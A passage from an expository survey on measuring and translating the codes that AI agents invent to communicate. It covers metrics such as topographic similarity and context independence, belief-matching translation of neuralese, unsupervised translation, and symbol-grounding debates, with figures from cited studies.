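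But code 2 is as orderly as code 1. Its first symbol gives the cell, and its second is "b" when the agent should move and "a" when it should handle the key or the door. If the analyst replaces "key held or not" with "move or handle", code 2 scores 1 and code 1 scores −0.5. Each code scores perfectly under one list of features and poorly under the other, though both give every situation its own message. Irrelevant features also affect the score. If the analyst adds wall colour to the original list, there are eight states, and code 1's score falls from 1 to 0.73 because its messages ignore colour.

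The choice of distance measure has a similar effect. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), agents communicated how many objects of each type were present. Their codes scored low when the researchers counted only whether two numbers differed, and much higher when they measured how much the numbers differed.

What the score reveals about an agent's state abstractions also depends on whose features go into the calculation. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) explain in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* that researchers who work with images either compare the features that the agent's own network extracts or count differences in attributes that people have assigned. Using the agent's features ties the score to its representation, but a high score does not show what those features are. With human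 attributes, a high score is easy to interpret, but a low one may mean that the code has no structure or that its structure follows other features, as in code 2.

*Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) also objects that the measure defines structure too rigidly because it leaves out context and the forms of words. A positive score doesn't always result from learning, so the 2018 paper on symbolic and pixel input compared its trained agents with untrained ones.

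Context independence measures whether each concept has a symbol of its own. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) introduced it in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, where a speaker tells a listener to carry out tasks such as collecting two yellow blocks. For each concept c, the analyst finds the symbol v_c that most strongly indicates it, meaning the symbol with the highest p(c | v). The score averages over all concepts in the set C:

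CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c).

The score reaches 1 only if each concept always gets the same symbol and that symbol stands for nothing else. In one code the agents invented, which scored 0.74, "7" always marked yellow, but blue was "8" for one or two blocks and "9" for three. Bogin and colleagues caution that scores are comparable only between settings with the same numbers of symbols and concepts.

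The researchers estimated the probabilities with a statistical model from machine translation that ignores the order of symbols. This lowers the context independence of code 1, where "a" means "left" in the first position and "no key" in the second. Each symbol seems to have two meanings, so the score is only 0.5. Using four different symbols instead of reusing two would raise it to 1 without giving an observer any more information about the state.

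A low context-independence score therefore doesn't show that a code leaves out information. Bogin and colleagues also tested an artificial speaker that had a fixed, unambiguous but randomly chosen sequence for each task. Anyone with its dictionary could identify the task exactly, yet it scored only between 0.09 and 0.17. Regular codes can score low too. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) describes a speaker that used the letters b, d and e for red shapes and c, f and a for the same shapes in blue. A vertical line was "b" in red and "c" in blue, and a square was "d" in red and "f" in blue. A person reading the table can see the pattern, but no single letter means "red". As *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) describes it, context independence measures only how well messages align with concepts, so it doesn't show whether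 the listener acts on the messages.

### The same knowledge in different codes

Even with well-chosen features, what an observer reads in a code depends on how the code was trained. In *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language* (2024), Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues varied this training but kept the source of the messages the same. They used 225 navigation tasks in 4×4 mazes, each with a goal and at most one walled-off cell. For each task, a separate teacher network learned the optimal values of four actions in each of 16 cells, a total of 64 numbers.

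An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then restore it, turned the 64 numbers into a message of five numbers. A student network received this message and its own coordinates, and had to find the goal without seeing it or the walls.

In one version, training the autoencoder minimized

(1 − κ) ‖Q̃ − Q‖ + κ ‖m‖₁,

where Q stands for the teacher's values, Q̃ for the restored values and m for the message. The second term favours messages with many values near zero, and κ sets its weight. The other version added a penalty for the student's failures. Its main part was (1 − P)⁴, where P is the probability that the student reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps.

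To compare the resulting codes, Wieczorek and colleagues grouped the messages by wall position and then, separately, by goal location. For each grouping they calculated

β = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance).

A β near 1 means that messages in the same group lie close together and the groups lie far apart.

| What training rewarded | β for wall position | β for goal location |
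|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.875 | 0.133 |
| Reconstruction and the student's success | 0.655 | 0.342 |

When training aimed only for reconstruction and sparsity, the messages formed a separate cluster for each wall position, and goals varied within the clusters. When training also aimed for the student's success, the messages formed a gradient instead of clusters and split clearly by whether the student's first step should go up or right. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that the messages had come to describe the policy more than the maze. The figures support a shift in that direction, but wall position still accounts for nearly twice as much of the variance as goal location.

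These shares measure how prominent a feature is in the message, not how much information about it the message contains. Suppose a message were one number, 100 times the index of the wall plus the index of the goal. Nearly all its variance would come from the wall, yet anyone could read off the goal exactly. In the experiment, the student's feedback even improved the reconstruction of the teacher's values, so the drop from 0.875 to 0.655 does not indicate that the messages had lost information about the walls.

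The teachers were the same kind of network, trained the same way in both versions, and no signal from the student reached them. But an observer who matched messages to states would have given two different accounts of how "the agent" organizes its tasks. In the notation m = g(φ(s)), φ is what the teachers had learned, and it stayed fixed while the training changed g. Each teacher dealt with only one task, so the grouping of tasks existed only in the autoencoder.

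Topographic similarity was also higher with feedback, whether the researchers compared messages with the layout of the tasks or with the teachers' values. However, they measured it by the slope of a fitted line, which, unlike a rank correlation, also rises when messages spread further apart. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence unless the messages were on a common scale.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the feedback-trained encoder fixed and changed the source of the messages by feeding it the student's own action values. The share for wall position fell to 0.033, while the share for goal location rose to 0.776. The student had learned about each maze only through a five-number message, and its action values apparently contained little information about the walls. A change in a code can come from the speaker's knowledge or from the training of the channel, and readers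 can't tell which from the messages alone.

### Automating the search for rules

Automated tools can do much of the counting. The algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues groups messages by one attribute of the input at a time, such as the shape of an object. It looks within each group for positions where every message has the same symbol, or for several positions that vary together. It then discards positions that are the same in all groups, since they don't help distinguish the groups. The result is a list of rules that link patterns of symbols to attributes.

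The researchers tested the algorithm on a referential game with drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation. In one setup, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three distinguished some of the shapes, and one pattern meant that both shapes were filled in but different, though it did not identify which was which. No symbol carried information about the spatial relation. The algorithm could find the "both filled" rule only because the researchers had added that property to the list of attributes by hand.

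With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners picked the right image about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per speaker. For one speaker, each rule filled every variable position and stood for a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding". Such a code is more like a phrase book than a grammar, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work well on codes of this kind.

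A rule that requires the same symbol in every message of a group also fails when the speaker makes occasional exceptions. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, instead use mutual information, which tolerates noise. Their algorithm compares sequences of symbols with combinations of features and selects the sequence and combination whose occurrences are most informative about each other. It then removes the cases where the two occur together from the log and repeats the search on the rest. In one game, it paired the symbol 32 with "circle" and the sequence 7, 7 with "not blue".

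On artificial languages with a known dictionary, the algorithm recovered the pairs of form and meaning much better than the alternatives. Languages that agents invent have no true dictionary to check the results against. Boldt and Mortensen also assume that someone has already broken each meaning down into parts such as "not" and "blue", so the algorithm doesn't discover the units of meaning itself.

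### Agents that speak only when it matters

Counting works poorly when an agent's messages are informative only some of the time. Suppose an agent reports the key correctly in one step out of five and sends a random message otherwise. Over the whole log, its messages match the key 60% of the time and carry an average of about 0.03 bits each, compared with a full bit in the informative steps.

*Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) reports agents of this type in two games. In one, based on the video game Pong, two players must keep two balls from getting past them. In the other, called Collectors, two players must reach targets before the targets expire. The players can't see each other, so they need messages to divide the work, but only when it isn't obvious who should go where.

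Wolff and colleagues used saliency to track how agents used messages during training. Saliency is the size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to each part of its input, so it is high where a small change in the input would change the output a lot. The share of steps in which a message had high saliency grew along with the agents' performance. The pattern was less clear for longer messages, and the researchers recommend saliency mainly for exploratory analysis.

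To find the important moments in an episode, the researchers replaced each incoming message with every alternative and measured how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed. The effect spiked at certain steps. As a check, they replaced messages with noise either only in these sensitive steps or only in the rest. With one-symbol messages in Pong, noise in the sensitive steps cut the average episode from 844 steps to 444, close to the 460 steps when all messages were noise. Noise in the remaining steps cut it only to 803. In Collectors, noise in the sensitive steps cut episodes from 231 steps to 47, while noise in the rest did no harm.

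These tests show when a message matters, but not what it means. To study meaning, the researchers trained diagnostic classifiers, which work like probes but here took messages as input. They used only sensitive steps and tested the classifiers on separately recorded data. For Pong, they guessed that the players tell each other which of them is higher up. Classifiers identified the higher player from the messages alone in 68% to 72% of cases, depending on message length. For Collectors, they guessed that the players use messages to decide who goes for which target, so they labelled each step with the targets the players were heading for five steps later. Classifiers predicted these labels with 66% to 79% accuracy.

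When the classifiers also received everything one player observed, accuracy rose to between 88% and 96%. The messages may make full sense only in context, or the observations may reveal much of the answer by themselves. A classifier trained on the observations without the messages would help distinguish these explanations, but Wolff and colleagues do not report one. They consider the second explanation less likely because the agents rely on messages precisely when their observations are ambiguous.

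An accuracy of about 70% on a question with two possible answers is also consistent with a different meaning. The Pong players might be signalling which ball they intend to catch, which would often, but not always, match which player is higher up. Testing this would require labelling the steps again, this time by intended ball.

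## How can an invented code be translated into human words?

An analyst who matches messages to states has to supply a list of state features. If the list omits the feature the agents communicate about, their messages can look like noise. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) instead collected examples of what people say in the same situations as the agents, and searched for the human phrase closest in meaning to each agent message.

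"Neuralese" refers to codes that have no alphabet and whose messages are vectors of real numbers, with 64 numbers per vector in this case. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), agents built on language models now exchange vectors for intermediate steps and use natural language where people need to oversee the result.

In the hardest game in the 2017 paper, two agents must each drive a car to a goal on a small road map without colliding. Neither can see the other's car, but they can exchange messages. They could succeed by reporting their exact coordinates at every step, or by announcing only when they enter and leave the intersection. If they spoke English, anyone could tell which strategy they were using.

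### Messages that produce the same belief

Machine translation normally learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody speaks both English and neuralese to provide such pairs. Matching each agent message to the phrase people use most often in the same states can produce wrong translations, because people and agents may choose to talk about different things in the same state. Andreas and colleagues give the example of a hard mathematical question that one speaker answers with "not sure" and another with "yes". The two answers occur in the same situation but have different meanings.

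Their alternative is to compare the beliefs that messages produce. Suppose the speaker is in state s, the listener observes some context c, and the speaker sends m. A listener who knows how likely the speaker is to send m in each state can use Bayes' rule to work out which state the speaker is probably in:

β(m, c) = p(s | m, c) = p(m | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′, c),

where the sum runs over all possible speaker states s′. This distribution over states is the message's meaning. It exists for a vector as much as for a sentence, so the two can be compared directly. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

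D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(s) log [β(s) / β′(s)],

which is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The score of a human phrase w as a translation of m is the expected divergence over the situations in which both are likely:

q(m, w) = E[D(β(m, c) ‖ β(w, c))].

The translation of m is the phrase with the lowest score.

The two-cell corridor shows how matching beliefs differs from using co-occurrence. Suppose an agent sends the vector m whenever it holds the key, the four combinations of cell and key are equally likely, and the listener observes nothing. The belief for m then gives probability 0.5 to each of the two situations with the key. People playing the same game say "okay" in half of all turns, whatever the situation. They say "got the key" in 36% of turns with the key and, by mistake, in 4% of turns without it. Co-occurrence translates m as "okay", because people holding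 the key say it most often. But "okay" leaves all four situations equally likely, so its divergence from m is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). "Got the key" gives each of the two situations with the key a probability of 0.45, so its divergence is only 0.11, and matching beliefs selects it.

In realistic games there are too many situations to sum over, so the algorithm takes samples:

1. It draws a speaker's state and a listener's context at random from the game, and then several other states that the speaker could be in, given the same context.
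2. It calculates how strongly m and w each point to the true state and to the alternatives, which gives two small belief distributions.
3. It computes the divergence between them and averages over many draws, giving more weight to those in which both m and w are likely.
4. It repeats this for every phrase on a list and keeps the one with the lowest score.

The comparison relies on two learned models. One is trained on records of human speech to predict what people would say in each state. The other learns to imitate the agent's messages, but without access to the agent's memory. If a message depends on something the agent remembers but no longer observes, the translator treats that part of its meaning as random.

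Matching beliefs also helps when people use a mixture of strategies. For example, some drivers may describe their position on the map, while others describe it relative to something else. If an agent's messages exactly match one group's phrases, and the groups share no phrases, the method chooses that group's phrases even if the group is small.

### The right belief or the right action

A message's meaning could instead be the action it produces in the listener. Andreas and colleagues give an example where this definition can lead to the opposite translation. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes. The other has only two words, "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The shape with few sides is large. Of the two shapes with many sides,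 the hexagon is large and the other is small.

A translator designed to give the listener the right belief translates "hexagon" as "many". The listener then thinks the hexagon and the small shape are equally likely, and has to guess which lever to pull. If the translator is instead designed to produce the right action, it translates "hexagon" as "few". The listener then correctly pulls the "large" lever, but wrongly believes that the target has few sides.

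"Few" is the better translation for two robots that only need to cooperate, but it gives a person who wants to know what the agent represents the wrong answer, even though its effect is good. Andreas and colleagues based translation on beliefs because they wanted to help people understand a system's "representational abstractions" as well as work with it.

They also proved a limit on how much reward the listener can lose through this choice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the best action given its belief. If a translation's score is at most D, the listener's expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than if it had understood the original message.

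The proof uses the total variation distance δ between the two beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so on average it is at most √(D/2). Under the translated belief, the listener's chosen action looks at least as good as the action it would have taken with the original message. The expected reward of each action differs by at most δ between the two beliefs, so the chosen action is actually worse by at most 2δ. On average, this is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

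The guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. For "got the key", with a divergence of 0.105, it allows a loss of up to 0.46, nearly half the largest possible reward. It guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 0.5. For "hexagon" translated as "many", the divergence is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18, which is more than the listener could lose.

### How well it worked

Andreas and colleagues tested translations by having a listener read a translated message and choose which of two states the speaker had been in, so random guessing would succeed half the time. When people's phrases were translated for an agent, the listener was the trained agent. When agents' messages were translated for people, the listener was a simple statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people's choices 77% of the time in the driving game.

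*Translating Neuralese* also reports results for two referential games, one with patches of colour and one with photographs of birds.

| Game and direction | Random translation | Co-occurrence | Matching beliefs | Same listener, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
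| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Translating by matching beliefs worked better than translating by co-occurrence in every row of the table. For colours, the model human did slightly better with translated messages from agents than with messages from people, and Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better way of describing colours. In the bird game, the translations suggested that the agents told birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour, which is the kind of information an observer wants about an abstraction.

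The driving results are much weaker. An accuracy of 0.57 closes only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the same listener's accuracy with human messages. Translating by co-occurrence did worse than translating at random, so an observer who relied on it would have done better to ignore the messages.

A second test measured cooperation by replaying a human driver's recorded moves and messages, translating the messages for an agent, and letting the agent drive the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with matched beliefs, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents using their own code averaged 1.93. The first two methods both led to 67% of games being completed. Better translation of meaning thus made little difference to cooperation in this game.

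### What a phrase list cannot express

The translator can only choose from phrases that people have already used. The colour phrases were single words, and the bird phrases were the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in a set of descriptions. The driving phrases were messages of one to three words that players had sent more than three times. No translation could express a message such as "I'm going north unless you are". Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats phrases as separate items without internal structure.

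In a follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for structure in the message vectors. They paired the vectors with human expressions that were true of the same things, and found simple vector operations that correspond to "not", "and" and "or". Such operations could in principle extend a dictionary beyond the phrases it lists.

The method also needs examples of what people say in the same situations as the agents. For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games on five road layouts. Collecting such examples is feasible for an eight-by-eight grid, but not for tasks that people cannot do or would not talk about.

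The most serious problem for transparency is that the algorithm always returns a phrase, even if nothing on the list fits. Suppose the corridor agent has one message for situations where it should handle the key or the door, and another for situations where it should move. The "handle" message covers the left cell without the key and the right cell with it. "Got the key" fits only one of these situations and "no key yet" fits only the other, and each has a divergence of 1.20 from the agent's message. "Okay" has a lower divergence, 0.69, so the algorithm picks it. An observer would take the message for filler, although it carries a full bit of information about the state.

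An observer who sees the divergence score beside each translation can tell a good match from a forced one, though not what the agent meant instead. A message that really was filler would match "okay" with a divergence of 0, and "got the key" matched its message with 0.11. How often translations are forced depends on how many of the agents' concepts match no human ones.

Translation preserves the lower bound on an agent's distinctions. Each phrase depends only on the message, so states that get different phrases must have had different messages. However, the ordinary meanings of the words may not match the agent's categories. If an agent's messages are translated as "magenta" and "olive", the agent must separate two sets of colours, but the boundary between those sets may differ from the boundary between the words.

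### Translation without paired examples

Some codes can be translated without examples of people speaking in the same situations as the agents. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) explain why this can work in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. Most wrong translators would turn the agents' messages into sentences that make little sense taken together, so the right translator should be the one whose sentences are the most plausible as a whole.

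Their illustration uses three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader also has four English sentences, "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "herring eat small crustaceans", but doesn't know which of them match the Welsh ones. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same, so the two words match. "Eog" must then mean "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

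The inference works because the facts form an uneven pattern that fits together in only one way. In a simplified model of such patterns, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit on the translator's error that has two parts. One part shrinks as the translator sees more text. The other, which is proportional to

log n / (α²d),

does not. Here n is the number of things that the target language can name, d is the average number of facts about each, and α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts. If a code has few facts per item, some ambiguity can remain however many messages the observer collects.

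The corridor's code is an extreme case. If an agent sends A and B equally often, once per episode, then "A means key" and "A means no key" produce equally plausible collections of sentences. No amount of text can show which translation is correct without information about the states.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on agents that played a referential game with photographs. The sender described a photograph with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to pick it out of ten. The researchers trained a translator on the agents' messages and on English captions that people had written for the same set of photographs. The translator received no photographs and no information about which caption belonged to which message.

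A language model first learned English, then continued training on the agents' messages, so that it represented both languages in the same space. In the third and last stage, it practised restoring damaged sentences in each language. It also practised back-translation, in which it translated a sentence into the other language and learned to recover the original from the result.

The researchers varied how similar the nine wrong photographs were to the target. They measured the translations mainly by BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. Here they used the best match among five human captions.

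| The wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | Entropy of messages (bits) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category, none from the target's | 78% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| From the target's category (other giraffes) | 71% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Random | 80% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| From the same broad group (a cow for a giraffe) | 77% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Any (untrained agents) | 14% | 14.3 | 0.07 |

Codes were easiest to translate when the wrong photographs came from different categories. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game encourages senders to convey the category, as captions do. The most varied code, which came from the game with animals of different species from similar broad groups, was the hardest to translate. Each game had only three codes, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain, but the first game's codes were fairly clearly the easiest.

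These scores are low in absolute terms. For comparison, the same system scored 5.7 BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, though it had fewer Chinese captions than agent messages to learn from. Another measure, CLIP, rates how well a text fits a photograph. Translations of the best codes scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages.

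### Fluent sentences with invented details

Levy and colleagues found that translations often capture the main subject but add something that isn't there. For a table with a laptop and a second monitor, the translation was "A table with a laptop and a mouse." Other translations turned a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal into a child, changed a red and white bus to blue and white, and added a dog to a group of people on a beach. These examples come from the thousand best-scoring translations, so typical ones are presumably worse. The same problem occurs in Chinese, where a caption about two zebras came out as a herd of elephants.

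Such errors are hard to avoid because a message can't carry more information about the photograph than its entropy, which was between 7 and 9 bits for the trained agents in the table. That is enough to choose among a few hundred equally likely descriptions. The captions average more than ten words and draw on a vocabulary of 28,000, so a translation of similar length has to get much of its detail from the translator's knowledge of what captions usually contain. In one case the sender repeated a single symbol six times, and the translation was "A man riding a skateboard down a street." The photograph's caption mentions a man, a skateboard and a pavilion.

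An observer therefore can't assume that each word of such a sentence matches a distinction the agent makes. Comparing the translations of different messages is safer. If one translation contains "bus" and another contains "bathroom", the agent distinguishes at least some photographs of the two. But even the broad subject of a translation can be unreliable. In a separate test, each photograph showed a single concept. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one broad group, such as animals. That share exceeded nine-tenths for only 23% of the messages.

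Both agents also used the same image network, which had already learned human object categories from images labeled by people. Levy and colleagues list this as a limitation. Agents that learned to see from scratch might develop codes that fit captions less well.

A translator for one code also does not help with another. The researchers repeated the same game from different random starting points, and the photographs on which translation succeeded had almost no correlation from one resulting code to the next. They conclude that each run produces its own language.

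Untrained agents are an easy baseline to beat because their messages have no usable pattern. A stricter comparison would also score each translation against the wrong photograph, to show how much of the score comes from sentences that fit many photographs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this kind of control for verbalizers and finds that picking out the right case is an easier test than rejecting false accounts of it. The two-state guessing test for neuralese is the easier kind, because a sentence can pass with one correct word and several wrong ones.

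Levy and colleagues propose that future work also translate a message into English and back, then check whether the receiver still finds the photograph. This would reveal information lost in the English version, but not a consistent mistranslation. If the system always turned "zebra" messages into sentences about elephants, and those sentences back into "zebra" messages, the receiver would still find the photograph.

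For longer exchanges, an observer can test a translator from its output alone. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) describes a test that translates a conversation turn by turn and checks whether the result makes more sense in its original order than in a random one. This can expose invented details, because a detail invented in one turn is unlikely to fit the next. The test agreed closely with the usual comparison against reference translations, both on human languages with little data and on constructed languages. It doesn't work for a game in which the sender speaks only once, since a single message has no turns to shuffle.

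### Decoding when part of the state is hidden

Matching beliefs requires access to the agents' states, which an observer may not have. Someone who intercepts messages between two robots might see how the listener moves but not what either robot observes. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, Cope and McBurney (2025) compensate for the missing information by assuming that both agents act optimally.

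In their example, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends a message, and a listener that sees only its own location walks to the goal. Each step reduces the reward, so an optimal listener never takes a detour or walks into a wall. Suppose the grid is four cells by four, and the listener moves right, right and up after the message "0011". To have room for these moves, it must finish in one of the two right-hand columns and in one of the top three rows. That leaves six of the 16 cells as possible goals.

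Other episodes with the same message narrow down where the goal can be. If the listener moves left, up and up after "0011" in one episode, the goal can't be in the last column and must be in the top two rows, which leaves two cells. If it moves down in another, the goal can't be in the top row either. The observer can then conclude that the message stands for the third cell of the second row, without ever having seen a goal or a starting position.

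The translation depends on which strategies the observer considers. A speaker could say "Go to tile 9!", which lets the listener choose its own route, or "Go Up!", which fits only routes that begin by going up. On a five-by-five grid, naming tiles requires 25 messages and naming directions requires four. One walk may fit both readings, just as the symbols that Kajić and colleagues mapped could stand for places or for routes. Cope and McBurney point out that the observer's set of candidate strategies must include the one the agents actually use. A larger set is more likely to include it but can make the calculation impossible.

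They also trained a network to decode the messages on a five-by-five grid. It predicts the goal from the message, and the listener's starting point from the message and the moves. It then simulates the game from those predictions with an optimal policy, compares the simulated moves with the real ones, and adjusts its predictions to reduce the difference. After training, it identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for the last. Its wrong predictions were still close to the real goals, which suggests that a partial decoding can show which messages have similar meanings.

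The test favoured the method because the researchers assigned one message to each goal, instead of letting agents invent the code, and because the listener followed the same policy that the decoder used in its simulations. An agent whose abstraction merges states that call for different actions would sometimes act suboptimally, which would make the decoder's inferences from its moves wrong. The method also can't recover anything that doesn't affect the listener's actions, since those are its only evidence. If a speaker reported the colour of the corridor's wall, the listener would walk the same way whatever the colour, so the decoder couldn't work out what the message meant.

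### Codes designed to be readable

Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the form of the messages in advance. The agents in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) exchange long vectors that a fixed procedure decodes into pairs of attributes and values, and a program turns these into sentences. In a combat game based on StarCraft, a decoded message gives the sender's health to within a tenth, its last two moves, and the positions of the allies it can see. But the messages can only include attributes the designers provided for, so an agent that relied on some other feature of the battlefield could not report it.

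## Why can agents communicate well without sharing human concepts?

An agent's messages can be ambiguous in two ways. An observer may not know which states a message groups together, because many partitions fit a short record, though more observations usually narrow them down. An observer may also not know what a group represents, and this can remain unclear even after the record includes every state that occurs in training.

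Suppose every key in an agent's world is yellow and nothing else is. The agent sends the message A whenever it sees a key. The observer knows exactly which training states get A, but "key" and "yellow" describe those states equally well. Translating by matching beliefs doesn't help, because both words would lead a listener to expect the same states.

The difference matters when the agent meets a grey key. If it groups objects by shape, it will treat the grey key like any other. If it groups them by colour, it will ignore the grey key and may try to open the door with a banana. Both groupings partition the training states in the same way, but they differ on other states that could occur.

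### Quine's rabbit and Harnad's dictionary

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described an ambiguity that is harder to resolve. A translator is among speakers of a language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She checks by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits all these answers too, since there is never a rabbit without its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than saying the fact is hard to discover.

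Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees and tables. Quine answered that once we adopt a theory of nature, it settles the facts about trees but still leaves all the rival translations open.

The yellow keys are an easier case, because a grey key could show which reading is right. An observer who wants to know an agent's φ also doesn't have to choose between Quine's rival readings, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" apply in the same possible states and so give the same partition.

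In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked what connects symbols to the things they refer to. He compared a system that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. People can interpret the system's symbols, but that interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed tying the basic symbols to sensory input through learned detectors, which pick out the features that reliably separate members of a category from nonmembers.

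In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that whether a system's internal states refer to things in the world depends on the system having the right kind of causal history with the world. Having a body or several senses is neither necessary nor sufficient. They argue that some language models have this kind of history, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback.

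Agents that play games with pictures do connect symbols to sensory input, but they may do so through features that people would never choose. Harnad distinguishes discrimination, a relative judgment of whether and how much two inputs differ, from identification, an absolute judgment that an input belongs to a certain category. A person can tell two animals apart without knowing what either is. A referential game with two pictures directly rewards only discrimination.

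### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested what agents in such a game learn about the pictures. They rebuilt the 2017 referential game with two photographs and one-symbol messages. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object, and each pair showed two different kinds. A network already trained on human labels to classify objects turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, which each agent then converted into its own representation.

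In the same-image game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the different-image game, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the target was a beaver, each agent saw a different beaver, which should have encouraged them to communicate about beavers instead of details of one photograph.

Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the representations using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each network, they computed how similar its activations were for every pair of pictures. The RSA score of two networks is the rank correlation between their lists of similarities. Topographic similarity is the same kind of calculation, with messages in place of one network's activations.

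A high score between two agents doesn't show that either agrees with the input. For example, among two avocados and a telephone, the avocados are the most similar pair in the input. If both agents reverse the input's similarity ranking of the three pairs, they score 1 with each other, but each scores −1 with the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni expected successful agents to preserve the similarities in the input, which already reflected kinds of object. In the 96 of 100 training runs where the agents succeeded at the same-image game, their similarity scores were 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents scored lower with each other (0.39) and higher with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

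Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike in the agents' representations, with a standardized similarity of 1.94 in the input and 0.57 in the sender. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results contradict the harmless explanation that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it, which would have made photographs of the same kind of object more alike.

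The results changed less than one might hope in the different-image game. Only 19 runs succeeded, and in these the agents scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input.

The researchers then tested trained agents on random noise, which contains no objects at all. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training game | Same-image test | Different-image test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
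| Same-image | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained only on photographs could thus communicate about noise almost as well as about photographs, or even slightly better than in the game they trained on.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which input was the target in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, and the sender's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of them. They suggest that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target alone, so a symbol might mean something like "the brighter one". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sender that named each target separately would also change its symbol whenever the two targets had different names. With the 100 symbols of the main experiments, used equally often, that would happen in 99% of pairs. A better test would keep the target and replace the other input, because only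 a sender that compares the inputs would have a reason to change its symbol.

Vocabulary size might offer better evidence. Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with vocabularies from 1,000 symbols down to two. If a sender used two symbols as names for kinds of object, the two pictures would have the same name in about half of all pairs. The receiver would have to guess for those pairs, so it could succeed at most about 75% of the time. If the symbols instead meant "brighter" and "darker" than the other picture, they would be enough for nearly every pair. So if agents with two symbols also came close to 100%, they must have been comparing the pictures.

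The agents may have kept some information about objects despite the low RSA scores. RSA reflects the features that dominate the similarities, so a probe might still have been able to identify the kind of object from the activations. The noise test gives more direct evidence that the agents could succeed without such information.

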